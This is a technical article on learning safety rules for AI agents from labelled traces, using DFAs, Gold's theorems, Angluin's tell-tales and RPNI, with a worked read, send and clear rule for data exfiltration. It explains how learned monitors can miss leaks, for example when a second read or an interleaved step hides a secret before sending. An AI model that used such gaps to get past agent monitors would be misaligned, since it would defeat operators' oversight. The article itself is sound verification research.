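# Whether safety specifications can be learned from finitely many labelled behaviour traces

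## Traces, labels and rules about forbidden behaviour

Learning a safety specification from examples means using recorded runs of a system, some marked safe and others unsafe, to work out a rule for identifying the sequences of actions the system must never carry out. This is a problem in grammatical inference, the part of computer science that studies how to recover a formal language from samples of it. It has a new use in AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions one after another, such as running a command, opening a file or sending a message, and software carries them out and logs them. Reviewers mark some of the logged runs safe or unsafe. The aim is then to find a rule that classifies every future run, including runs unlike any the reviewers saw, and to know how far to trust it.

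The labels often exist already. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that users label agent behaviour during ordinary work, whenever they approve or reject a borderline tool call that the agent asks them to confirm.

### Why not just write the rule

The defences that ship with today's agents are largely handwritten rules, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). A typical rule checks only the pending call, such as by blocking a money transfer above some amount or asking before any deletion. Such rules miss hazards that lie in the order of actions. Ma and colleagues note that reading credentials is harmless and calling an outside service is routine, but doing the first and then the second may be data theft. A rule against this has to specify how actions are ordered in time, and people are surprisingly bad at writing rules of that kind.

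The best evidence concerns linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard notation for such rules with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave students and researchers short English sentences to translate into LTL. In the two later student rounds, 47% of the answers were wrong. Among 29 researchers, all of whom had met LTL before, 28% were wrong. The most common mistake was leaving out an "always", which can turn a rule about the whole run into a rule about its first moment. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues reported a follow-up survey at a symposium on the finite-trace version of the logic, where about a third of the formulas were wrong. The samples are small, and Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues acknowledge that a tool for checking what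 a formula means might have reduced the errors, but the results show that an expert's first draft of a temporal rule can't be assumed to be right.

A language model can write the formula instead, but somebody has to check it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) treats this as a central difficulty, because readers without training in formal methods struggle to tell whether a valid LTL formula matches the original requirement. Much of the appeal of examples is that a single concrete run is usually easier to judge than a formula.

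Handwritten rules also become outdated because they stay fixed while engineers update the model, add tools and revise prompts. Ma and colleagues describe how a guardrail that fitted the agent at launch later raises false alarms on harmless work or misses new hazards. Their system repairs existing rules using labelled runs.

### Traces and safety properties

A trace is a finite sequence of actions recorded during one run of a system. In the theory, actions come from a finite alphabet Σ, and Σ* is the set of all finite traces over it, including the empty trace ε. Real logs can hold more than actions: in Ma and colleagues' format, each event also includes a timestamp, a snapshot of the state and the tool's output. Anyone applying the theory to such logs has to decide how much of this to include in the alphabet. The choice matters because uploads of two different files become the same letter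 unless the alphabet distinguishes them.

A labelled trace is a trace marked as permitted or forbidden. The label applies to the whole trace because an operator often sees that a session ended badly without knowing which action was at fault.

A specification, or rule, is a set L ⊆ Σ* of permitted traces, and it forbids all others. A rule is consistent with a sample if it labels every trace in the sample correctly. The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner may choose from. It might contain every rule that a finite-state machine can check, or only those expressible with a few LTL operators. Much of what follows depends on its size.

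Most rules that people want for agents are safety properties. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the formal definition for infinite runs. A set P of runs is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is a point i such that no continuation β of the first i steps leads back into P:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

Informally, a trace violates a safety property when some "bad thing" happens at an identifiable moment and nothing afterwards can repair it. In the 2014 survey *Variations on Safety*, Kupferman calls a finite beginning of a trace a bad prefix if every continuation of it violates the property. Any finite extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix.

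For finite traces, this gives a simple test. A rule is a safety property exactly when its set of permitted traces is prefix-closed, meaning that every prefix of a permitted trace is also permitted. Suppose a safety property permits a trace t but forbids a prefix u of t. Then u has a bad prefix x, possibly u itself. Since t also extends x, the property forbids t, a contradiction. Conversely, suppose the set L of permitted traces is prefix-closed and u is outside L. No extension of u can be in L, because then u would be in L too, so u is its own bad prefix. The rule "a run must end with the secret cleared" is not a safety property, because it forbids a run that reads the secret and stops but permits the same run with a clear added at the end.

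The restriction has a practical reason. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch a run step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. If the policy forbids a prefix but permits a longer run that begins with it, the monitor has to stop the run at the prefix, because the run might end there, and this blocks the longer run too. Such monitors can therefore exactly enforce only safety properties, and not quite all of those. Rules whose violations cannot be detected from any finite prefix need other tools.

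### The read, send and clear rule

One small rule will serve as the example throughout. There are three actions:

- r: read a secret
- s: send something outside
- c: clear the secret from memory

The rule forbids s after an r unless a c has come since that r.

It extends Schneider's automaton for the policy that no Send may follow a FileRead. Adding c lets the system return to a state where sending is allowed. Rules of this form are in use or close to it. *Tether* (2026) includes a policy that forbids an agent from uploading a copy of a sensitive file unless the agent has rewritten the copy since making it, so rewriting corresponds to c.

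A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) with three states can check the rule in the example. A DFA has a finite number of states, one of which is the start state, and each action taken from a given state leads to exactly one next state. The DFA reads a trace one action at a time and accepts or rejects it depending on the state it ends in. A set of traces is a regular language if some DFA accepts every trace in the set and rejects all others.

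| State | on r | on s | on c | A trace ending here is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean (start) | holding | clean | clean | permitted |
| holding | holding | violated | clean | permitted |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | forbidden |

No row leads out of "violated", so every extension of a forbidden trace is also forbidden, as prefix closure requires. The table needs at least three states. A send is allowed after ε but is a violation after r, so those two traces must lead to different states. The trace rs needs a third state because it is already forbidden, while ε and r are not.

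Running five traces through the table gives them these labels:

| Trace | States, in order | Label |
|---|---|---|
| s r | clean, clean, holding | permitted |
| r s | clean, holding, violated | forbidden |
| r c s | clean, holding, clean, clean | permitted |
| r s c | clean, holding, violated, violated | forbidden |
| r c r s | clean, holding, clean, holding, violated | forbidden |

In the fourth trace, the agent clears the secret too late. In the fifth, it clears the secret in time after the first read, but then reads the secret again.

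With only these three actions, the rule amounts to "never s directly after r", because the automaton is in "holding" exactly when no violation has occurred and the last action was r. The two rules differ once there is a fourth, neutral action, say w for waiting. The trace r w w w s is then a violation, even though s does not directly follow r. The automaton still needs only three states, since it records the read by staying in "holding" for however long the waiting lasts.

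Agent policies now take a similar form. In *Trident* (2026), a policy is a finite-state automaton with typed registers that hold data such as values from earlier tool results. The policy's security language contains every finite allowed prefix, so the monitor can check each call before the agent makes it.

Prefix closure also lets a learner infer more from each label. A learner who knows that the target is a safety property can infer from the permitted trace r c s that ε, r and r c are also permitted. If r s is forbidden, then so are r s c and every other extension of r s, so the fourth trace in the table adds no information. But a forbidden label doesn't identify the step where the violation happened. If the learner knows only that r c r s is forbidden, the violation might have happened at any of the four steps, and the learner needs other traces to narrow it down.

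### Why the sample never settles it alone

A learner that has only the five labelled traces cannot tell the read, send and clear rule from a rule that forbids sending whenever the reads so far outnumber the clears, because both fit all five labels. Somebody might sensibly have meant the second rule, in which each clear cancels one read. On new traces, it makes errors in both directions. It permits c r s, which the true rule forbids because the clear came before there was anything to clear, and it forbids r r c s, which the true rule permits.

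The learner could exclude this rival by considering only regular languages, since no DFA can compare two counts that can grow without limit. Infinitely many rivals remain. For each number k, let Pₖ enforce the read, send and clear rule during the first k actions and permit anything afterwards. Every Pₖ is regular, because a DFA can count up to a fixed k, and every Pₖ is a safety property. The longest trace in the sample has four actions, so Pₖ fits the sample for every k ≥ 4. These rules are all different, and all are dangerous, because Pₖ allows an agent to perform k harmless clears and then read the secret and send it.

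More traces do not change this, because every finite sample has a longest trace. If that trace has length n, Pₖ fits the sample for every k ≥ n.

Just as many rival rules are too strict, such as those that forbid every trace longer than k. Schneider observes that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original one, and that the strictest policy permits no runs at all. An overly strict rule leaks no secrets, but it can make the agent useless, and consistency with the sample does not prevent this error either.

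So the learner needs information that is not in the sample. One possibility is a bound on the size of the rule, which no set of traces could supply. If the learner knows for certain that three states are enough, there are only 3⁹ · 2³ = 157,464 ways to fill in the table above, many of them describing the same rule. Each wrong rule disagrees with the right one on at least one trace, so a sample containing one such trace for each wrong rule, correctly labelled, leaves only the right rule.

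How far a sample narrows down the possible formulas therefore depends on the hypothesis class, and even small changes to the class matter. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the formula "p holds now and at the next step". Three labelled traces single it out among formulas built from p and q with "next" and "and". If the class also allows "or", they no longer do, because "p holds now and at the next step, or q holds now" fits the same traces.

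### Four meanings of "learnable"

Researchers have made the missing assumption precise in different ways, and a claim that a class of rules is "learnable" can mean any of four things.

- Identification in the limit, the notion behind E. Mark Gold's theorems of the 1960s, means that as examples keep arriving the learner settles for good on a correct rule after finitely many of them, though it may never know that it has.
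- A characteristic sample is a finite labelled sample from which one given learner outputs the correct rule, whatever further correctly labelled traces anyone adds.
- A unique characterization is a finite labelled sample that only one rule in the hypothesis class fits, so that every consistent learner must output that rule.
- PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", means that from randomly drawn labelled traces the learner finds, with high probability, a rule that errs rarely on further traces from the same source.

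## Learning from permitted runs alone

Many logs contain no marked violations. An agent may have worked for months without an incident, or the operator may have kept only the runs that went well. If every logged run was permitted, the learner gets only examples of what the rule allows. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that such examples are not enough to identify some very simple rules, however long the log grows.

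### Gold's model

Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* was partly about how people learn to speak, but its model applies to any set of finite sequences. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) restates the model in a survey of later work. The learner receives a text, an infinite sequence of permitted traces in which each one appears at least once, in any order. After each trace, the learner guesses a rule. It identifies the target in the limit if it eventually reaches a correct rule and never changes its guess again.

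A learner that always names the same rule trivially identifies that rule, so the model is interesting only for classes of rules. A class is identifiable from text if a single learner identifies every rule in the class from every text for that rule.

### Why permitted runs are not enough

The actions are again r (read a secret), s (send) and c (clear). For each number n, let Aₙ be the rule "at most n sends", and let A be the rule "any number of sends", which forbids nothing. Cutting actions off the end of a trace never adds a send, so all these rules are prefix-closed and therefore safety properties. They are also regular, since a DFA with n + 2 states can recognise Aₙ by counting sends up to n.

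Suppose the longest burst of activity in the log so far contains m sends. The log then fits Aₘ, every Aₙ with a larger n, and A. A cautious learner guesses Aₘ. This works if the truth is some Aₙ, but if the truth is A, the learner never stops raising its guess. A bolder learner jumps to A at some point. If the truth is Aₙ, no later trace will contradict that guess, because A permits everything that Aₙ permits. As Lange and colleagues put it, an overgeneralised guess can't be detected from text.

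Gold proved that no other learning strategy avoids this problem. If a learner identifies every Aₙ, an adversary can build a text for A on which that learner never settles. Let w₁, w₂, w₃, … be a list of all traces.

1. The adversary shows w₁ and picks a number n₁ large enough that "at most n₁ sends" permits it. It continues with traces from a text for this rule. Since the learner identifies the rule, it must name it after finitely many traces, and the adversary stops there.
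2. The adversary shows w₂ and picks a number n₂ > n₁ large enough that "at most n₂ sends" permits everything shown so far. It continues with a text for the new rule. The whole sequence would be a valid text for that rule, so the learner must eventually name it.
3. The adversary repeats this with w₃, w₄ and so on, each time with a larger limit.

The resulting sequence contains every wᵢ, so it is a text for A. But the learner outputs a new rule in every round, so it never converges. Hence no learner identifies both A and every Aₙ.

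Gold stated the theorem for any class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. The proof uses only an infinite chain of ever larger rules and their union, so it also applies to the class of all regular safety properties, which contains A and every Aₙ. The same problem arises for the read, send and clear rule, because adding "and at most n sends" to it, for each n, gives a chain whose union is the original rule.

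The theorem depends on allowing traces to appear in any order. Gold also proved that if a primitive recursive function (a simple kind of program) generates the sequence, permitted traces are enough to learn an enormous class of languages, because the learner can search for a program that reproduces the sequence. Real logs aren't generated this way, since their order depends on what users ask for. The theorem is also about identifying the rule, and generating new permitted traces can be much easier. In this example, traces without any sends are always safe to produce.

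### Violations alone

A learner given only forbidden traces, such as a log of incidents, fails for the same reason. Let b be some action, such as switching off an audit log. For each n ≥ 1, let Bₙ be the rule "b is forbidden within the first n steps", and let B be "b is always forbidden". These are regular safety properties too. The set of traces that Bₙ forbids grows with n, and the union of these sets over all n is the set of traces that B forbids. The adversary can therefore repeat the argument above with forbidden traces in place of permitted ones.

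However, a learner that generalises as little as possible makes opposite errors in the two cases. With permitted runs alone, it is too strict, which reduces usefulness but doesn't permit violations. With violations alone, it forbids only what it must to account for the incidents, so it may permit other violations. If the latest b in the incident log came at step 40, it guesses B₄₀ and permits b at step 41. Guessing B avoids that danger, but if the truth is B₄₀, no further incident will show that the guess is too strict.

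### When both labels arrive

Gold's positive result assumes an informant, his term for a sequence in which every possible trace eventually appears with its correct label. An informant is enough to identify any class of rules that a program can list, provided the program can also decide whether each listed rule permits any given trace. The regular languages are one such class, because a program can list all DFAs in order of size and run each of them on any trace.

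The method is learning by enumeration. After each labelled trace, the learner guesses the first rule on the list that is consistent with all labels so far. Suppose the correct rule first appears at position k. Each earlier rule is wrong about at least one trace, and is eliminated when that trace eventually arrives with its label. Since there are only finitely many earlier rules, all of them are eventually eliminated. The learner then guesses the rule at position k and never changes its guess, because no label contradicts that rule.

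For the read, send and clear rule, the list of DFAs by size starts with 2 one-state machines, 256 two-state machines and 157,464 three-state machines. The rule is one of the three-state machines. Each new guess is further down the list, so the learner changes its guess fewer than 157,722 times.

The theorem doesn't limit how many traces the learner needs, though, or the errors in its guesses along the way. The informant may repeat harmless traces a million times before showing that r s is forbidden, and until then the learner may be guessing a rule that permits the leak.

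The learner also gets no signal that it has succeeded. Any finite sample also fits some Pₖ, one of the rules that stop enforcing anything after k actions. An informant for that Pₖ could have started with the same traces, so the learner can never safely announce that its guess is correct. Shafer's lecture notes (2021), which share the title *Language Identification in the Limit* with Gold's paper, present limitations of this model as part of the motivation for PAC learning, which replaced it as the popular formal model of learning in the 1980s.

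An informant is also hard to obtain. A well-behaved agent produces few violations, so somebody has to supply them. That person can write down the trace r s and label it forbidden without letting the agent carry it out.

### Classes that permitted runs can settle

If no violations are available, the remaining option is to restrict the class of rules. In 1980, the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out exactly which restrictions are enough. Her condition uses tell-tales. A tell-tale for a rule L is a finite set T of traces that L permits, chosen so that no strictly smaller rule in the class permits all of T. In symbols, for every rule L′ in the class:

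T ⊆ L′ ⊆ L ⇒ L′ = L.

Once the learner has seen T, it can guess L without any risk that the correct rule is a smaller one contained in L. As Lange and colleagues state the result, a program can identify the class from text exactly when some procedure lists a tell-tale for each rule, though the procedure needn't indicate when a tell-tale is complete.

Tell-tales are necessary because a successful learner must be able to reach a point where no further trace from L changes its guess. Otherwise an adversary could keep changing the learner's guess while still showing it every trace of L. The traces seen up to that point form a tell-tale. If a smaller rule L′ in the class permitted them all, the learner would keep guessing L on a text for L′ that began with those traces, and so get L′ wrong.

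Tell-tales are also sufficient for learning. The learner guesses the first rule on its list that permits every run seen so far and whose tell-tale, as far as the procedure has listed it, is among those runs. When the guesses settle on a rule, that rule permits everything the true rule permits, and the true rule permits every run in the guessed rule's tell-tale, so the two rules must be equal.

This explains why learning failed in the example of the sends. A trace of n sends is a tell-tale for Aₙ, because no rule with a lower limit permits it. But A, which sets no limit, has no tell-tale, because any finite set of traces has a largest number of sends, and some Aₙ therefore permits the whole set. An operator who knows that some limit exists can drop A from the class, and the cautious learner then succeeds.

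Angluin also gave a simpler sufficient condition, finite thickness, which requires that each trace belong to only finitely many rules in the class. For example, it holds for the class of patterns built by writing actions in sequence and repeating parts one or more times. If parts can instead be repeated zero or more times, and there are at least two actions, the class is no longer identifiable from text. No infinite class of safety properties has finite thickness. Every safety property that permits any trace also permits the empty trace, so the empty trace belongs to infinitely many rules in the class.

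A finite class always has tell-tales: for each smaller rule inside L, pick one trace that L permits and the smaller rule forbids. Consider rules that specify only which actions may come first and which action may directly follow which. Call them pair rules. There are finitely many for any finite alphabet, and they are all safety properties. With just r, s and c, the read, send and clear rule is a pair rule, since it amounts to "never s directly after r". Three traces form a tell-tale for it:

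- r
- c
- s s c c s r c r r

Each of the three actions starts at least one of these runs, and together the runs contain all eight permitted pairs. Any pair rule that permits these runs therefore permits every run that the true rule permits.

The learner permits only the first actions and pairs that it has seen. If the true rule is a pair rule and every logged run was permitted, its guess is never too permissive, even before it converges. Lange and colleagues describe other identifiable classes for which any successful learner must sometimes guess a rule that permits forbidden runs.

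The guarantee no longer holds if the true rule is outside the class. For example, if there is also a neutral action w for waiting, the traces r w and w s are both permitted, so the learner adds the pairs "r then w" and "w then s". It then permits r w s, which leaks the secret, and more permitted runs will never correct this mistake.

### An automaton built from agent logs

Almost the same method, applied to real agent logs, gives an automaton that takes little compute to build and is useful for prediction. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, tested the method on twelve public datasets of runs by coding, web, desktop, phone and customer service agents. They cite Gold's theorem and do not try to identify the full language behind the logs.

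Their program first turns each message in a run into an activity, such as the name of the tool that the agent called. It then arranges all runs in a prefix tree, where runs share a path until they differ. Next, it merges all nodes reached by the same activity. In a run that goes user, search, edit, search, execute, the two search nodes become one, so the path from search to edit and back becomes a loop. Finally, it drops any transition that occurs only once across all runs, unless that transition is the only way out of its node.

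The merge leaves one state per activity plus a start state. Each state records only the last activity, so the automaton is a pair rule, apart from the dropped transitions. Across the twelve datasets, it has between 7 and 43 states. This small size follows from the construction and depends on how coarsely the program describes the runs. For the coding agent SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues grouped 175 raw commands into seven categories, so the automaton can't express a rule about a single command.

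Replay fitness measures how well the automaton covers new runs. It is the share of a run's steps for which the automaton has a transition, and it was at least 0.997 on held-out runs from every dataset. The automaton also rejected all randomly generated sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled real ones on the eight datasets of real runs with outcome labels, so it doesn't simply accept everything.

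Cho and colleagues also give a bound on how many runs the method needs. Let r now stand for the number of transitions, and suppose that runs are independent and each transition occurs in a run with probability at least p_min. The chance that N runs all miss a given transition is at most (1 − p_min)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−N·p_min). The chance of missing any of the r transitions is then at most r·e^(−N·p_min). This is no greater than δ when

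N ≥ (1/p_min) ln(r/δ).

For SWE-agent, with 51 transitions, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives about 693 runs. The argument for this bound counts a transition as found after one sighting, but the method's last step usually deletes transitions seen only once. Requiring sightings in two different runs closes this gap and raises the figure only to about 920. The fitness curves suggest that the automaton covers most behaviour after a few hundred runs anyway.

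The comparison with RPNI is much less informative because Cho and colleagues ran it without the forbidden traces it needs. RPNI is a standard algorithm that merges states of the prefix tree as long as no trace marked forbidden becomes permitted. Without forbidden traces, nothing blocks a merge, so the textbook algorithm should end with a single state that accepts everything. EDSM, a related algorithm, did that in the same experiments. RPNI instead produced between 382 and 63,897 states and ran into a 120-second time limit on most datasets. Cho and colleagues report compression of up to 3,036 times relative to these results. Alergia is a fairer comparison because it is designed for positive examples, and it needed between 1 and 6 times as many states.

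### Habits and prohibitions

The bound of 693 runs would be a guarantee about a safety rule if every logged run were permitted, the rule were a pair rule, and the agent used every permitted pair often enough. The logs in the study meet none of these conditions. They mix successful and failed runs, and 84.3% of the SWE-agent runs failed. The automaton includes harmful pairs of actions that the agent performs regularly and leaves out harmless pairs that it never used.

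The method recovers which activity tends to follow which. Much of this order comes from the software around the model. On three customer service suites, a single automaton built from the runs of four language models replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. In the airline suite, only a user message can follow a text message from the agent, so the automaton captures whose turn it is but not whether the agent's action on that turn was allowed.

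The automaton's short memory is also a serious limitation. About half of all steps in the SWE-agent runs are user messages, which connect the agent's different activities. After each message the automaton is in the same state, whatever the agent did before. If a message comes between reading a secret and sending it, the automaton's state no longer shows the read, which is the r w s problem in real data. Skipped steps can also go undetected, and under a rule like read, send and clear, one skipped step can turn a permitted run into a leak. When Cho and colleagues deleted one activity from runs in the telecom suite, 39% of the altered runs still replayed perfectly.

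Replay fitness alone predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Cho and colleagues got the higher figures, up to 0.94, by training a classifier on outcome labels. Its features include how often a run visits each state, the message lengths and number of errors in that state, and how surprising the run's transitions are.

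| Dataset | Kind of agent | Runs | States | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | web navigation | 8,337 | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | mixed, with safety labels | 1,000 | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | desktop | 5,000 | 25 | 0.890 |
| SWE-agent | coding | 2,000 | 25 | 0.799 |
| SWE-smith | coding, synthetic | 500 | 10 | 0.703 |

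These are good results for such a small model, and the automaton clearly helps. On SWE-agent, its features beat simple run statistics such as length and activity counts by about 8 points. Using these features to stop runs early is harder. After about a third of the run, a monitor with two simple rules reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.904 on SWE-agent, but flagging every run would have scored 0.914 because so many of them fail.

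In most of these datasets, a run counts as a failure if the agent didn't complete its task, even if it broke no safety rule. Only ATBench has safety labels. The classifier's result of 0.894 on ATBench depends on being trained on runs marked unsafe, and it gives each run a risk score without specifying which sequences of actions are forbidden.

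## A small labelled sample that determines the rule

A teacher who knows the read, send and clear rule can choose traces that a log might never contain. Six well-chosen, correctly labelled traces are enough for RPNI, a standard learning algorithm, to recover the rule exactly, even though infinitely many other rules fit the same six. The traces work because they suit the way RPNI generalises, so the guarantee depends on both the sample and the algorithm.

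### Characteristic samples

A characteristic sample must lead its learner to the correct rule even when the learner also receives other correctly labelled traces. One reason for this requirement is that it gives identification in the limit. Gold's informant eventually presents every trace in the sample, and from then on the learner outputs the correct rule whatever else arrives.

The other reason is to prevent cheating. A teacher could encode the automaton as a trace, and the learner could decode it. But if anyone may add further correctly labelled traces, some of them may encode other rules, and the learner can't tell which ones came from the teacher. Angluin and Fisman (2024), in *Constructing Concise Characteristic Samples for Acceptors of Omega Regular Languages*, therefore show that if L₁ and L₂ are different rules with characteristic samples T₁ and T₂, at least one trace in T₁ ∪ T₂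 gets different labels under the two rules. Otherwise T₁ ∪ T₂ would agree with both rules, and the learner would have to output both.

Learning by enumeration already has characteristic samples, but they can be enormous. In 1978 Gold asked for something more practical, and de la Higuera (1997), in *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference*, refined it into the criterion that researchers now use. A class is identifiable in the limit using polynomial time and data if there is a single learner that meets two conditions:

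- From any sample, it computes a consistent rule in time polynomial in the length of the sample.
- Every rule in the class has a characteristic sample whose length is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the rule.

The length of a sample is the sum of the lengths of its traces, so a teacher can't get around the second condition by using a few very long traces.

Neither condition is very useful alone. Angluin and Fisman describe a learner that meets the first by running the slow enumeration method for a limited time and falling back on a default rule consistent with the sample if time runs out. The teacher then has to pad the sample with extra traces until the time limit is long enough, which could take an impractically large number of them. For the second, they show that any class has characteristic samples in which the number of traces grows only linearly with the length of the rule's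 description, if the learner's running time is unlimited.

The size of a rule also depends on its representation. A nondeterministic finite automaton can have several possible next states for the same state and action. Such automata recognise the same languages as DFAs, sometimes with exponentially fewer states. Gold showed in 1978 that DFAs meet the criterion, but de la Higuera proved that nondeterministic automata do not. For the rest of this section, the size of a rule is the number of states in its smallest DFA.

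### How RPNI works

Oncina and García published RPNI, short for "regular positive and negative inference", in 1992. It works as follows.

1. RPNI builds a prefix tree from the permitted traces. The tree has one node for each prefix, and a node is accepting if a permitted trace ends there.
2. It puts the nodes in order, with shorter prefixes first and prefixes of equal length in alphabetical order. The start node ε is settled, meaning that it will be a state of the final automaton.
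3. It takes the first unsettled node that is one action away from a settled node, and tries to merge it into each settled node in turn.
4. To merge, it redirects the edge that led to the unsettled node so that it leads to the settled one. If the merged node now has two edges for the same action, RPNI merges their targets too, and continues down the tree until every action again leads to a single node. This is called folding. A merged node is accepting if any of its parts was.
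5. It runs the forbidden traces through the result. If the automaton accepts one of them, RPNI undoes the merge and tries the next settled node. If no merge survives, the unsettled node becomes settled.
6. It returns to step 3 until every node is settled or merged.

The finished automaton rejects any trace that takes an action for which the current state has no edge.

In another version, illustrated in *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages*, the tree also contains the forbidden traces, and a merge fails if it would join an accepting node to a rejecting one. *Constructing deterministic ω-automata from examples by an extension of the RPNI algorithm* (Bohn and Löding, 2021) instead starts with a single state and adds one transition at a time, creating a new state only when no existing state can be the transition's target. This gives the same result as RPNI on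 finite traces, and the paper extends the method to some rules about infinite runs.

### Six traces for the read, send and clear rule

Let the alphabetical order be c, r, s. The teacher supplies these traces:

- permitted: s s, c s, r r and r c s
- forbidden: r s and r r s

The prefix tree has nine nodes, in the order ε, c, r, s, c s, r c, r r, s s and r c s. At first, only the four nodes where a permitted trace ends are accepting. RPNI then tries six merges.

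| Merge tried | Effect of the merge and folding | Forbidden traces accepted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| c into ε | c loops at ε; node c s joins node s, which becomes accepting | none | kept |
| r into ε | r loops at ε, so a read leaves no mark | r s, r r s | undone; r is settled |
| s into ε | s loops at ε, which becomes accepting; node s s joins ε | none | kept |
| r c into ε | c leads from r back to ε; node r c s joins ε | none | kept |
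| r r into ε | a second read leads from r back to ε | r r s | undone |
| r r into r | r loops at r, which becomes accepting | none | kept |

Two nodes are left:

| State | on r | on s | on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε (accepting) | r | ε | ε |
| r (accepting) | r | no edge | ε |

This is the automaton for the rule, with ε as "clean" and r as "holding". The missing edge replaces the third state, "violated", because any trace that would follow that edge is rejected from then on.

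Other rules also fit the sample. P₃, which enforces the rule for the first three actions and then permits everything, agrees with all six labels because no trace in the sample has more than three actions. A different consistent learner could output P₃, so the six traces do not uniquely characterize the rule, although they are a characteristic sample for RPNI.

### What goes wrong without one forbidden trace

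Suppose the teacher leaves out r r s. The first four merges go as before, because r s alone is enough to keep r apart from ε. But at the fifth merge, r r into ε, no forbidden trace objects any more. RPNI keeps the merge and finishes with this automaton:

| State | on r | on s | on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε (accepting) | r | ε | ε |
| r | ε | no edge | ε |

A second read now takes the automaton back to the start, where sending is allowed. The automaton therefore permits "read, read, send", so an agent could leak a secret by reading it twice before sending.

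The automaton also has the smaller fault of rejecting the trace r. This happens because no permitted trace in the sample ends at the node for r, and RPNI doesn't use the fact that the rule is prefix-closed. Adding r to the permitted traces makes the second state accepting, which corrects this fault but doesn't stop the leak.

No permitted trace can expose an error, because the automaton would have to reject that trace, and it rejects only forbidden ones. Once both states are accepting, the automaton rejects a trace only if a send occurs in state r. Only a read leads into state r, so that send comes directly after a read, and the true rule forbids it too. The automaton therefore accepts every trace the true rule permits, and also some that it forbids.

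RPNI would also keep making the same merges if the teacher added every permitted trace of up to a thousand actions, and its output would still permit r r s. Angluin and Fisman point out more generally that "polynomial data" is not a worst-case measure, because arbitrarily large samples may still lead the learner to a wrong rule. The bound guarantees only that some short sample leads it to the right one.

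Only a forbidden trace that the faulty automaton accepts can correct the error. The traces c r s and r r r s don't help, because in both the send follows an odd number of consecutive reads, and the automaton already rejects such traces. Adding r r s, c r r s or r r r r s blocks the bad merge, and RPNI then correctly merges r r into r.

### A recipe for any regular rule

A teacher can construct a characteristic sample for any DFA from three components. The teacher leaves out states from which no permitted trace can be completed, such as "violated".

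- The access string of a state is the first trace, in RPNI's order, that leads to it.
- The one-step extensions are the access strings followed by each possible action, as long as some permitted trace begins that way.
- A distinguishing suffix for two states is a continuation that ends in acceptance from one of them and rejection from the other.

*Learning DFA from Simple Examples* (Parekh and Honavar, 2001) sets out Oncina and García's two conditions on the sample. First, for the empty trace and each one-step extension, the sample must contain the trace itself if it is permitted, or some permitted continuation of it if it is forbidden. Second, whenever an access string u and a one-step extension v lead to different states, the sample must contain uw and vw with opposite labels, for some suffix w.

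In the example, the access strings are ε and r, and the one-step extensions are c, r, s, r c and r r. The action s distinguishes the two states. The first condition requires ε and the five extensions, all permitted. The second brings the total to eleven traces by adding c s, s s and r c s as permitted and r s and r r s as forbidden.

The teacher in the example used only six of the eleven traces because the other five are prefixes of permitted traces, so under a safety property they must be permitted too. RPNI doesn't make that inference, and it learns the correct rule without the five only because of the order of the actions. If r came before c, RPNI would try to merge r into ε while node s was still not accepting. Both forbidden traces would end at that node, so neither would block the merge, and the result would be wrong. Using all eleven traces avoids this problem, as does using a learner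 that marks every prefix of a permitted trace as permitted. *Polynomial characteristic sets for DFA identification* (2012) studies the effect of merging order more generally and gives a sufficient condition for short characteristic samples to exist.

The recipe also includes more traces than RPNI needs. With the order c, r, s, RPNI finds the right automaton from just the four traces c s, r r, r c s and r r s.

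The recipe works because RPNI rejects every merge of nodes that lead to different states of the true automaton. If an extension v and a settled node u lead to different true states, the sample contains uw and vw with opposite labels. Merging v into u makes both traces end at the same node. That node is accepting because one of the traces is permitted, so the automaton also accepts the forbidden one and RPNI undoes the merge. If u and v lead to the same true state, folding joins only nodes that also share a true state, so no correctly labelled trace can contradict the merge. RPNI therefore keeps the first correct merge it tries, and each settled node stands for a different true state. The argument still holds if the sample contains extra correctly labelled traces.

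A sample can exercise every transition of a machine and still not determine it. *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (Giantamidis and Tripakis, 2016) gives an example with five traces that together use every transition of a small machine. Two of its states produce the same output, and none of the traces continues far enough to tell them apart, so the learner merges them and gets the wrong machine. Extending four of the five traces by one input is enough for the learner to get the right one. The trace r r s serves the same purpose in the example above. The permitted trace r r already covers the second read, but only the send after it shows which state that read leads to.

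### How large the sample is

Let the automaton have n states and the alphabet have k actions. A shortest path to a state never visits a state twice, so an access string has at most n − 1 actions and an extension has at most n.

Any two different states also have a distinguishing suffix of at most n − 2 actions. We can show this by putting two states in the same group when no continuation of up to j actions tells them apart. For j = 0 there are two groups, accepting and rejecting. Each time j goes up by one, either at least one group splits or no group will ever split again. There can't be more than n groups, so all splitting is finished by j = n − 2, and any two different states are then in different groups.

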